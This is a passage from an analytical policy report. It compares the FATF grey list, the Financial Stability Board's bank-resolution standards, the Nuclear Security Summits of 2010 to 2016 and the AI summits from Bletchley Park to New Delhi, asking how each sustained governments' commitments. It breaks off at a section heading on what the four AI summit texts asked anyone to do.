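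National regulators require banks to know who their customers are and to look harder at risky ones, and fine banks that don't. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. But regulators partly leave banks to work out which customers are risky. Banks therefore build scoring models that use a customer's country as one of the main inputs, and a FATF listing is easy to add. Regulators encourage banks to take the listings into account. When the lists changed in October 2026, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American institutions to consider the FATF's stance when reviewing their own policies, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) shows.

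Payments involving a listed country then take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks close their accounts there. Local banks respond by lobbying their government for stricter rules, which banks seldom do.

The timing fits this account. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF added terrorist financing to its mandate. Fewer than 10 countries had made it a crime in 2001, and by 2009 only about 20 had strong laws against it. The FATF began its present system of lists in February 2010, and by about 2015 the number of countries with strong laws had passed 100. Individual cases fit the account less well. Foreign bank lending to the Philippines hardly changed after the country was first listed and dropped steeply only when the FATF threatened to move it to a worse category. The FATF also had to threaten to suspend Türkiye from membership.

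### How much capital a listed country loses

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which found that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP when the FATF grey-lists a country. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion in inflows a quarter around the time of the listing. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each accounted for roughly 3 to 3.5 points.

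Listed countries differ from others in ways that also affect investment, which makes the effect of listing hard to isolate. Kida and Paetzold had quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which the FATF had listed. Their 2,842 possible control variables, built from measures such as interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings, were far too many for an ordinary regression. They used lasso, a machine-learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and again to find those that best predicted listing. They then ran a regression to measure the effect of listing while holding both sets constant. A variable that influences both investment and listing, and could therefore create a false link between them, is likely to be in at least one of the sets.

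The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent of GDP. Kida and Paetzold describe this as the range in which most countries' losses fall, but it measures uncertainty about the average loss, and individual countries' losses could vary much more.

The result also depends on the length of the period counted as the listing. The main estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement. With one quarter on either side the loss is 4.8 per cent, and with four it is 8.2 per cent. The longer period may capture more of the true effect, because investors may react early or late, or it may include the effects of other problems. Listings make up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations, so Kida and Paetzold adjusted the sample in several ways to give them more weight and still found losses of 6.3 to 7.5 per cent. None of these checks can rule out an unmeasured influence,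 such as a corruption scandal that alarms both investors and evaluators. Inflows also recovered after the initial drop, so the figure is not a permanent loss.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a newer paper from the Inter-American Development Bank (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, between a sixth and a third of the IMF figure. It measures only what the formal listing adds after investors have already reacted to the evaluation. It also compares flows just before and just after the publication date and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Delisting reversed only 40 to 70 per cent of the damage, probably because a foreign bank that has closed its accounts in a country has to pay to rebuild the relationship.

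Other estimates range from no effect to a large one. One analysis of payment messages, summarised by Kida and Paetzold, found 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments to listed countries. Morse's 2019 article found a fall of 15 to 16 per cent in bank inflows, but only ten of the countries in its sample had been on the list. When the sample includes all 47 countries that the FATF listed over a similar period, the effect shrinks to about 2 or 3 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that findings in this field are sensitive to the choice of sample.

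Some loss of capital after listing is likely, but the 7.6 per cent estimate looks high. The list may work even if the true figure is small, because finance ministers and local bankers expect listing to hurt. That expectation could weaken if enough countries are listed without noticeable harm.

### Unequal treatment and box-ticking

Most of the countries that follow the FATF's standards had no part in writing them. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (2024), a chapter in a book on financial crime, argues that the listing process is biased and disproportionately affects developing countries. The 2024 criteria address part of this complaint by shifting attention toward larger financial sectors. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, wanted the FATF to go further and apply higher standards to the financial centres that handle much of the world's illicit money, according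 to the institute's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

The FATF has listed European Union members, including Greece and Malta, and the United Arab Emirates, a large financial centre. It has never listed the United States, although evaluators in 2016 gave American rules on company ownership the lowest possible grade. A single bad grade does not put any country on the list, so this alone does not prove favouritism. But Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses fall mainly on emerging and developing economies, so even an impartial process would put more pressure on them than on rich ones.

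The other complaint is that countries pass laws but do little to enforce them. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states fully or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In field experiments, researchers found that banks often failed to screen customers as the law required, and that wealthy countries were among the worst.

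The FATF scores well on the five-part test. It has a mandate, staff, recurring work, detailed information about conduct, and a consequence that governments fear. But it has mainly changed legislation. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their evidence of financial pressure does not show that money laundering has fallen. The new round of evaluations puts more weight on whether the laws work, which is harder for governments to fake but also for evaluators to measure.

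### The forum that came before the board

The Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker body, the Financial Stability Forum. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the G7 finance ministers asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank, how national regulators could cooperate better. In February 1999 they adopted his proposal and created the Forum. It brought together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, mostly from the G7, with the international committees that write financial standards. Its handful of staff worked in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

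The forum could discuss weaknesses and propose changes, but its members had no duty to adopt its proposals or undergo review. Most large emerging economies did not belong to it. In April 2008, with the crisis already under way, it published a long list of recommendations, five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

### Washington and London

G20 leaders held their first summit in Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008. They attached a 47-item action plan to their declaration, divided into immediate actions, due by 31 March 2009, and longer-term ones. Most items named those responsible. Supervisors, for instance, had to set up a joint group for each major cross-border bank. The leaders also wanted the Financial Stability Forum to admit more emerging economies urgently, and promised to meet again by the end of April to review progress.

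The first deadline fell about a month before the leaders would have to account for the results, which gave officials a reason to finish. The forum already existed and could do some of the work. It expanded its membership in March 2009.

At their London summit on 2 April 2009, G20 leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, with a wider membership and a stronger mandate. Its members agreed to implement international financial standards and undergo regular peer reviews, which the forum had not required. The leaders endorsed the board's charter that September in Pittsburgh. In 2013 the board became an association under Swiss law, which made it a legal entity that could sign contracts but gave it no power over its members.

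The members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, along with bodies such as the IMF, the World Bank and the Basel Committee. Their representatives meet in a plenary, which decides by consensus. Large economies have more seats than small ones, but a member's determined objection matters more than its number of seats. The BIS provides the secretariat's offices and most of its money, so the board, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, does not depend on annual contributions from governments.

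The board conducts two kinds of peer review. In a country review, officials from other members examine one country's financial regulation, often following up on advice from the IMF and World Bank. A thematic review compares all members on one subject. The 2026 programme included a review of how governments would provide emergency public funding to a failing bank, according to JD Supra's *FSB 2026 Work Programme*. The board publishes the reports, and its chair writes to the G20 finance ministers before their meetings. Little else happens to a member that falls short, so the board relies mainly on embarrassment among peers, whereas the FATF can put pressure on a government through a list that banks use.

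### From a summit request to a rule for banks

The treatment of very large banks shows what the board can do. During the crisis, governments had used public money to rescue several banks whose failure would have damaged the whole economy. The G20 leaders wanted to avoid more such rescues.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2009 | In Pittsburgh, G20 leaders ask the board for proposals by October 2010 |
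| November 2010 | In Seoul, the leaders endorse the board's approach |
| November 2011 | The board publishes its first list, with 29 banks |
| September 2013 | In St Petersburg, the leaders ask for proposals by the end of 2014 on how these banks would absorb losses in a failure |
| November 2015 | The board publishes the final standard, and the leaders endorse it in Antalya |
| December 2016 | The US Federal Reserve adopts a rule for American banks |
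| June 2019 | The European Union adopts its own law |
| October 2021 | China adopts a rule with later deadlines |

The Basel Committee designed the scoring method behind the list. It measures a bank's share of the activity of the world's largest banks in five equally weighted categories: size, links with other institutions, complexity, cross-border business, and how hard it would be to replace the bank's services. The score is the bank's average share in hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 3 per cent of the total in every category scores 300. Any bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list and must hold extra shareholders' capital, with a higher surcharge for a higher score. At 300, the surcharge is 1.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, which count safe loans for less than risky ones. A bank with $1 trillion of these assets needs an extra $15 billion in capital.

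The 2015 standard addresses what happens if that capital runs out. It requires the banks to maintain a minimum total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which includes shareholders' capital and certain long-term bonds. If a bank fails, the authorities can cancel these bonds or turn them into shares, so that bondholders rather than taxpayers pay to rebuild it. Since 2022 the minimum has been 18 per cent of risk-weighted assets or 6.75 per cent of a broader measure of total exposure, whichever is higher.

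If the bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has a total exposure of $2.5 trillion, the first amount is $180 billion and the second is about $169 billion, so it needs the larger amount, $180 billion. The Federal Reserve's rule sets the second percentage at 7.5, so an American bank with the same assets and exposure would need $187.5 billion. The surcharge and other safety buffers are added to these amounts.

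None of this bound any bank until national authorities wrote it into their own rules, and they had some freedom in how they did so. China's banks had less experience of selling such bonds, and the standard gave banks from emerging economies until 2025 to meet the first minimum and until 2028 to meet the full one. The other listed banks met the full requirement by 2022.

In March 2023, Credit Suisse, one of the listed banks, was close to collapse. The Swiss authorities cancelled about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds, but they did not use the rest of its loss-absorbing bonds to rebuild the bank. Instead, they arranged a takeover by UBS and backed it with public guarantees. The board's work had given Switzerland the option of rebuilding the bank, but the government judged it too dangerous to use during a panic. No government has yet shown that the full procedure works on a bank of this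 size.

### Slipping implementation and the review of 2025–2026

The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) states that the board's decisions "shall not be binding". A member can therefore block a standard either by withholding consensus in the plenary or later by failing to adopt it at home. The second is easier, since a government can endorse a rule in Basel and then let it stall in a legislature or a regulator's consultation, where banks have more influence.

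This happened to the last part of Basel III, the main set of capital rules written after the crisis. The Basel Committee finished it in December 2017, and members were supposed to apply it from 2022, a deadline the pandemic pushed back to 2023. By October 2025 the United States had not adopted a final rule, Britain had postponed its start to 2027, and the European Union had applied most of the package but delayed the trading rules. Each delay made the next one easier to defend, because a regulator that went ahead alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage.

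In 2025 South Africa, as G20 president, asked the FSB to review how it monitors and encourages implementation. A small group of plenary members did the review, led by Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. The FSB had promised a "balanced and independent review" (FSB 2025), but a group of members led by a former chair is not very independent of the body it examines.

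The interim report, published on 13 October 2025, reviews about 15 years of reforms to the rules on very large banks, derivatives, Basel III, investment funds and other lenders outside banking, and crypto-assets. It concludes that members have not completely achieved full, timely and consistent implementation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025). A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* notes that the gaps persisted despite an active monitoring programme. FSB (2026) described the finding as a "slowdown in implementation" and said the next phase would look for its causes. The final report, due in 2026, was to recommend improvements in monitoring.

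Results vary by subject. Most members have laws for winding down a failing bank that match the board's standard. PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report* describes progress across banks, insurers and clearing houses as "evident but uneven". In 2013 the board tried to extend its list of very large institutions to insurers, but it suspended the insurers' list a few years later and dropped it in 2022.

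### What the 2008 crisis explains

The Financial Stability Forum resembled the board in many ways, with the same host, a small secretariat and no legal powers. It produced reports for nine years, and regulators changed relatively little. After the crisis, voters were angry about the rescues, so finance ministers could defend strict rules that banks would have defeated in 2006. The crisis also gave several governments an interest in stricter rules even without an agreement. The Federal Reserve went beyond the TLAC standard, and it might well have written a similar rule if the board had never existed.

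The crisis alone, however, did not make the G20 leaders keep their word. At the same Washington summit, they promised not to raise new barriers to trade or investment for twelve months, but they assigned no organisation to check this promise until they met again in London. By March 2009 the World Bank had found that 17 of the G20's members had taken measures that restricted trade. The comparison with bank regulation is imperfect, because protecting local jobs is more tempting in a recession than neglecting bank regulation.

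The G7 created the FATF to deal with drug money, without a financial emergency comparable to the one that preceded the FSB. Its first members already had strong reasons to cooperate, and it gained most of its influence after 2010, when its new lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls came into use. Neither a crisis nor a good design seems to have been enough on its own.

Design mattered most for how long the work lasted. The leaders asked for the loss-absorbing standard five years after Lehman failed, and the board finished it two years later, after the emergency had ended and press attention had faded. People were still assigned to draft it, and they still had the next G20 summit as a deadline. But the board found a slowdown in 2025 even though its secretariat, peer reviews and reports to the G20 were still in place. Regulators knew which rules they had not adopted, as did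 their colleagues in other countries, so a lack of information cannot explain the delay.

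## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

The Nuclear Security Summits held the attention of some fifty governments for six years and led to hundreds of actions. But unlike the Financial Stability Board, which kept its staff and reviews after leaders' attention moved elsewhere, the summits had no permanent staff, and the leaders ended the series in 2016 without creating one.

The summits dealt with the risk that terrorists might steal the material for a nuclear bomb. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium, which comes from spent reactor fuel. Producing either one takes a large industrial plant, so a terrorist group would have to get it from an existing stock. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union helped research centres in friendly countries acquire reactors that ran on HEU. At one point more than 50 countries had weapons-usable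 material, and many guarded it poorly.

Each government decided for itself how to protect its nuclear stocks. The Arms Control Association's *From Sprint to Marathon* describes the international approach to nuclear security before the summits as underdeveloped compared with the rules for nuclear safety or arms control. Governments did not always follow even the rules that existed.

### Choosing the guests and the subject

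President Obama called for a summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009. Laura Holgate led the small American team that designed it, and describes the work in a 2026 retrospective, *The Nuclear Security Summits*. In Holgate's view, experts already knew how to improve nuclear security, but governments lacked the political will to make hard and often expensive decisions, so the team invited leaders. It chose about 50 countries that together held more than 98 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. It kept the meeting outside the United Nations, partly to avoid UN negotiating procedures.

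The summits' narrow agenda left out disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons and the right to nuclear energy, which governments were already arguing about in Geneva and New York. Negotiators never settled how far the summits should cover nuclear material in military programmes, although these hold most of the world's stock. In practice, the work concentrated on civilian material and, later, on radioactive sources from hospitals and industry that someone could use in a "dirty bomb".

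| Summit | Countries | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | Communiqué, work plan, and a goal of securing all vulnerable material within four years |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | First national progress reports; 13 joint pledges |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | 14 joint pledges, including one on following international guidelines |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | 52 | Five action plans and a contact group; end of the series |

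Sherpas prepared each summit, as they do for the G7 and G20. They spent many of their meetings on the speaking order and the seating. Their deputies, the sous-sherpas, negotiated the communiqué, organised briefings on the threat and worked out what each country might promise.

### House gifts and gift baskets

Every country had to agree to the communiqués, which contained the usual caveats. The organisers therefore asked each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific step that the country would take or had just completed. No other country had to agree to it. In 2010 Ukraine, Canada and Chile were among the countries that promised to give up highly enriched uranium, and Mexico promised to convert a research reactor to low-enriched fuel, which cannot be made into a bomb. American embassies and senior officials had lobbied for many of the gifts, and the United States often offered technical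 help.

From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as "gift baskets". Any participant could start one, and the only real requirement was that other countries support it (Cann, Davenport and Parker, *The Nuclear Security Summit*, 2016). Between 3 and 35 countries signed each. Some were precise, such as a plan to produce medical isotopes without highly enriched uranium. Others mostly expressed support for work already under way elsewhere. Azerbaijan, China, Gabon, India and Saudi Arabia had signed none before the last summit.

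A gift basket removes the veto that weakens consensus texts, since reluctant governments can stay out. But those may be the governments whose participation matters most. This was less damaging for nuclear security than it would have been for ozone. When Mexico gives up its HEU, thieves have one less place to steal it from, whatever other countries do, and Mexican companies do not lose business to foreign competitors, as CFC producers might have.

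The two-year interval between summits gave the pledges a deadline. No text required leaders to report back, but they expected to meet the same colleagues again, and few wanted to arrive with an unkept promise. Cann and colleagues call this a "forcing mechanism". Ukraine had promised in 2010 to remove all its HEU by 2012, and both it and Mexico finished in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. Argentina became free of HEU in April 2016, as the last summit was ending. These dates suggest that the summits sped up some removals, though several other participants finished at times unconnected with any summit. Ukraine's timing was fortunate, because Russia seized Crimea two years later.

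Deadlines also encouraged governments to announce things they had already done. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *2012 Nuclear Security Summit* (2012) describes the Seoul meeting as largely a review of past successes, though with some notable accomplishments.

### Who counted the results

No official body kept a record of the pledges. Two American non-profits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, did most of the counting, with money from foundations. Cann and colleagues found that countries made 60 national pledges in 2010 and had fulfilled more than 90 per cent of them by the Seoul summit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted more than 50 pledges from 29 countries in 2010.

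*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts 935 commitments over four summits, an average of 18 for each country. Supporters quote this total more often than any other number. By an earlier count, the first two summits produced only about 160 new national pledges, so the larger number probably includes many smaller items. For example, Argentina's profile in the 2018 report lists hosting the first sherpa meeting before the Seoul summit.

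Both reports rely mainly on what governments wrote about themselves. Before the Seoul summit, governments rejected the organisers' proposal for a common reporting form, and some objected to reporting on non-binding promises at all. More than 90 per cent of participants did submit reports in 2012 and 2014, a real change in a field where secrecy had been normal, but each government chose what to include. The researchers sent draft profiles to the embassies in Washington for comment, which could correct mistakes but was unlikely to reveal failures.

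Some reports of fulfilled pledges are easier to check than others. The United States has records of the uranium that other countries shipped to it, and treaty ratifications are public. But when a country says it has improved training for guards, outsiders have almost no way to tell whether the guards are any better. Governments declared in 2014 that they had met the original four-year goal for civilian material, but this was also hard to check because there was no binding standard for what counted as secure and there were no inspections.

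### Uranium, ratifications and money

The removals are the best-documented result. Cann and colleagues report that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, and Kutchesfahani and colleagues put it at 22 by 2018. The "more than 50" that some accounts use as the starting point is the historical peak, and much of the fall came before the first summit. The count also excludes very small stocks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2023 NTI Index Report* (2023) includes only countries with at least a kilogram of the material.

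Fourteen countries got rid of their last HEU between December 2010 and August 2017. Five of them, including Serbia and Uzbekistan, never attended a summit. The United States had been running programmes to remove such material long before 2010, so some of the participants would probably have given theirs up anyway, only later. Countries recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium during the summit years. Hundreds of tonnes remained, mostly in countries with nuclear weapons.

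The summits also helped bring stronger law into force. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly covered civilian material during international transport. In 2005 its parties adopted an amendment extending it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. The amendment needed ratification by two thirds of the parties, but only 34 countries had ratified it by March 2010, 18 of them future summit participants. The summit communiqués urged ratification, and many leaders promised it as a "house gift", or national commitment. The amendment reached the required number of ratifications on the eve of the 2016 summit and took effect that May.

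Of the 35 participants that had not yet ratified in 2010, 30 had done so by mid-2018. So had 52 countries that never attended. The participants' record is impressive, but the larger number of non-participants shows that the summits were not the only cause. Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch sherpa, credits years of seminars and discussions with governments as well as the summits.

In an essay in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report, Nederlof also points out that the amended treaty excludes military material and has no verification measures. Parties must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about their laws on protecting material, but only a small portion of them had complied with the earlier version of that rule. On the five-part test, the treaty therefore has some recurring work and a channel for information, but very weak checks.

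The IAEA gained money for nuclear security, mostly through voluntary contributions. Its regular budget for this work rose only from €4.1 million in 2011 to €5.4 million in 2016, while voluntary contributions to its Nuclear Security Fund rose from €18 million to €47.5 million. By the last summit, about 90 per cent of this income depended on what governments chose to give that year.

The IAEA's peer reviews increased less. In these reviews, foreign experts assess how a country protects its nuclear material, at that country's request. The agency carried out 48 from 1996 to 2009, between three and four a year, and 27 from 2010 to 2016, about four a year. At the earlier rate, most of the later reviews might have happened without the summits, though supporters often list them among the summits' achievements.

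### How the series ended

Russia had attended the first three summits and was the only invited country to decline the fourth. In 2018, Holgate blamed "summit fatigue" for the other leaders' agreement to make the 2016 meeting the last.

The leaders divided the remaining work among five existing bodies: the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, and the Global Partnership, which funds work against weapons of mass destruction. They gave each body an action plan and, in the closing communiqué, resolved to carry out the plans "on a voluntary basis" (govinfo, 2016).

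The plans were weaker than they sound, because the summit had no authority over the five bodies they were meant to support. In the American Presidency Project's copy of the IAEA plan, many items begin with the word "advocate". One commits participants to advocate for the agency to continue coordinating nuclear security work. The IAEA had about 170 members, and most had taken no part in negotiating the plan. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Action Plan in Support of the Global Initiative* (2016) was subject to national laws, policies and "available resources". By contrast, the G20 leaders who created the Financial Stability Board were giving work to their own finance ministries and regulators.

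Forty countries also formed the Nuclear Security Contact Group so that the former sherpas could keep meeting. Canada was its first convener, and the IAEA (2016) circulated an invitation to any country that shared the group's goals. China and India were founding members, but Russia was not. The group was supposed to follow the action plans and keep officials in touch with industry and outside experts. Its leadership rotated among countries, and its members had no summit to prepare for.

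In The Hague, 35 countries made the strongest of the joint pledges known as gift baskets. They promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's security guidelines in their national rules, to accept peer reviews, and to ensure that people responsible for security were "demonstrably competent". The guidelines were voluntary, but a country that wrote them into its own law accepted a real obligation. In October 2014 the sponsors had the IAEA issue the pledge as an information circular, INFCIRC/869, which any member could join. Jordan joined in 2015, and China and India followed at the last summit in 2016.

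The IAEA distributes a circular at a member's request. A circular keeps a pledge open to new signatories, but it does not require the agency's staff to check whether signatories keep it. Holgate found in 2018 that there had been little action on INFCIRC/869 since China and India joined, despite diplomatic pressure. INFCIRC/912, a similar circular on reducing HEU, includes a reporting scheme. Twenty-one countries joined it, but Hiroshima for Peace, which surveys a selection of countries, found no new reports in 2021.

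### Nuclear security since 2016

Of the five bodies, Interpol and the Global Partnership continued to run training and fund projects. The Global Initiative, which the United States and Russia had led together, stopped work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Romania set up a replacement, but Russia, China and India are not members, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026). The Contact Group was "moribund" by 2025, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials* (2025).

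The IAEA's ministerial conferences were the most obvious successor to the summits. American diplomats tried to persuade ministers to bring national pledges to the conferences, as leaders had done at the summits, but largely failed. At the 2024 conference, the delegations could not agree on a final statement.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's index, which scores countries' laws, regulations and international commitments, gives the broadest picture of what happened inside countries. Scores improved substantially between 2012 and 2018. Neakrase (2020) reported that progress had slowed significantly over the previous two years and linked this to the loss of the summits. The initiative's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that in the index's 2023 edition, the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points.

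The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026) reports a steep decline in nuclear security in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 per cent of the material. The American score fell further than any country's had before, mainly because the US nuclear regulator had lost some of its independence. Elsewhere, rules on vetting staff and preventing insider theft remained weak or absent, and 47 countries had still not ratified the amended convention. But the index identifies 12 countries that have kept improving their own security and helping others.

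The index measures rules on paper and cannot show how well a guard force would perform. Its publisher also campaigns for more high-level attention to nuclear security. The timing doesn't prove that ending the summits caused the slowdown. Governments had completed many of the easier reforms by 2018, and a summit on nuclear theft probably would not have prevented the war in Ukraine or the changes at the American regulator.

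The number of countries with weapons-usable material is less open to dispute. It was 22 in 2018, and Holgate gives the same number in 2026. The decline in that number was the summits' clearest success, and it has stopped. However, the remaining countries include all nine with nuclear weapons, which were never going to give up their stocks through voluntary summit pledges.

### A handover or a loss of pressure

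Summit fatigue may have decided when the series ended, but leaving the work to existing institutions fitted its original purpose. Many diplomats feared at first that the summits would compete with those institutions. Holgate responds that the organisers designed the summits to strengthen them. A new secretariat would have duplicated work that the IAEA was already doing with trained staff, technical guidelines and a nearly universal membership. On this view, leaders should step in to break a deadlock and then leave the routine work to specialists.

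This argument has some support. Countries that removed their HEU have kept it out without further summits, and the amended convention remains in force. Governments also now generally accept that nuclear security includes protection against cyberattacks, an idea some important countries had resisted.

The handover can be criticised because the organisers had gone outside the United Nations system to escape its procedures, then returned the work to bodies that follow them. Holgate's own evidence supports this criticism. At the IAEA conference in December 2016, the countries that had been most active in the summits argued with each other over funding, military material and disarmament, eight months after their leaders had agreed on the action plans. The 120 or so countries left out of the summits were not the main source of these disputes. Holgate wrote that by 2018 working-level officials often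 seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

The leaders deliberately handed over the work, but they handed over much less than they needed to. Summit pressure was well suited to tasks that a country can finish once, such as shipping uranium abroad or ratifying a treaty. Vetting staff, testing computer systems and updating regulations have to continue every year. For those tasks, the leaders replaced a deadline that governments took seriously with voluntary plans that nobody had to report on.

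A small permanent staff could have collected reports in a common format and reminded governments of their promises. The Nuclear Threat Initiative does have staff, and in 2012 it began holding informal meetings between officials and experts to support the summits. These meetings have continued after the Contact Group stopped being active. The eighteenth took place in Ethiopia in July 2025, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Participants in 18th Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities Sound the Alarm* (2025). But staff could not have made Russia attend, and the Global Initiative's collapse shows how little an established forum can do when its two leading members fall out.

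The next formal deadline is in 2027, when the parties to the amended convention will hold a review conference. The treaty required only one such conference, five years after the amendment took effect, and a majority of parties must ask for any later one. Holgate had suggested using these conferences to revive the practice of bringing pledges and national reports.

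## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi: hosts, agendas and texts

The subject of the AI summits has changed with the host, whereas the Nuclear Security Summits kept one subject for six years. The first AI summit, in November 2023, dealt with catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems, and about 150 people attended. The fourth, in February 2026, dealt mainly with what AI could do for development, and the Indian government reported hundreds of thousands of visitors. The number of countries endorsing the closing text tripled over the same period, but none of the texts included a task that anyone would check they had done.

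| Summit | Host | Who took part | Closing text | Endorsers | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | 27 invited countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | No invited government |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | Nearly the same group | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China, from the ministers' text |
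| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Leaders and officials by invitation, plus a large public exhibition | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and two organisations at publication | No leading AI power |

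### Bletchley Park and Seoul: a small group and a narrow subject

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted to draw attention to the rapid development of AI and its safety risks, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a discussion paper by the Swiss ministries UVEK and EDA. The organisers focused on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available.

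The British government alone decided whom to invite. It chose 27 countries and the European Union (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2025). The guests included the United States and China, but also Kenya, Rwanda and Chile, which had no frontier developers. Including Britain, 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group without China met at leaders' level and agreed on a separate statement about safety testing. The series therefore had an inner and an outer circle from the start, with no written rule for who belonged to which.

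The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories' agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries. They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Getting the United States and China to sign the same warning was a diplomatic success, but signing required fairly little of them because the text left each country to choose its own policies.

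South Korea and Britain jointly organised the second summit six months later. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met by video on 21 May 2024 and adopted the Seoul Declaration, which added innovation and inclusion to safety as goals. Ministers from a larger group met the next day. Velasco and colleagues write that the summit brought together the same 28 participants as Bletchley, but the ministers' statement also lists Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley. China took part but did not join the statement.

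The ministers' text sets the most specific task in any of the four summits' texts. Governments would try to identify the point at which a frontier model's capabilities would pose severe risks without precautions, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. But the ministers named nobody to write the proposals, and Britain and South Korea would no longer be in charge when the proposals were due.

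### Paris: a broader agenda and two refusals

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and divided its programme into five tracks, of which safety was one. The others were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Working groups prepared each subject in advance, and companies, researchers and civil society groups held events around the main meeting. Investment was also prominent, and President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of planned private investment in AI in France.

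The closing statement included a short passage on safety, which praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary pledges companies had made there. The statement did not take up the Seoul ministers' work on severe risks. The new host had different priorities, and the series had no staff responsible for returning unfinished work to the agenda.

About 60 countries and organisations endorsed the Paris statement, including China, India and the African Union Commission, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials said the text offered too little practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Because Britain wanted more substance on risk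 and the United States wanted less regulation, no rewording could easily have satisfied both.

### New Delhi: more endorsers, and an American signature

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. Seven working groups covered subjects such as skills, scientific research, access to computing power, and safe and trusted AI. The summit was the first in the series held in a developing country, and its exhibition was open to the public. The Indian government reported pledges of more than $250 billion for AI infrastructure.

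Sources disagree about how many governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, mostly because they count different things. When India published the text on 21 February 2026, some news reports gave 86 endorsers, counting only countries, while the Indian government gave 88, including two international organisations. Later totals are slightly higher because other countries joined after publication. The best figure for the summit itself is 86 countries. India had delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, which is easy to do when a text gives its signatories no tasks.

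The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Yet Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The two positions are compatible because the declaration describes its initiatives as voluntary and non-binding, so the American government could sign without accepting any outside authority over its companies. Refusing a text like the one in Paris also causes diplomatic friction, and India removed the reason to refuse by softening the language.

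The American signature is therefore weak evidence that Washington's view of international rules changed between 2025 and 2026. It shows that the administration would stay in the forum and accept shared language on AI, provided nobody gained the power to review its actions.

### What the four texts asked anyone to do

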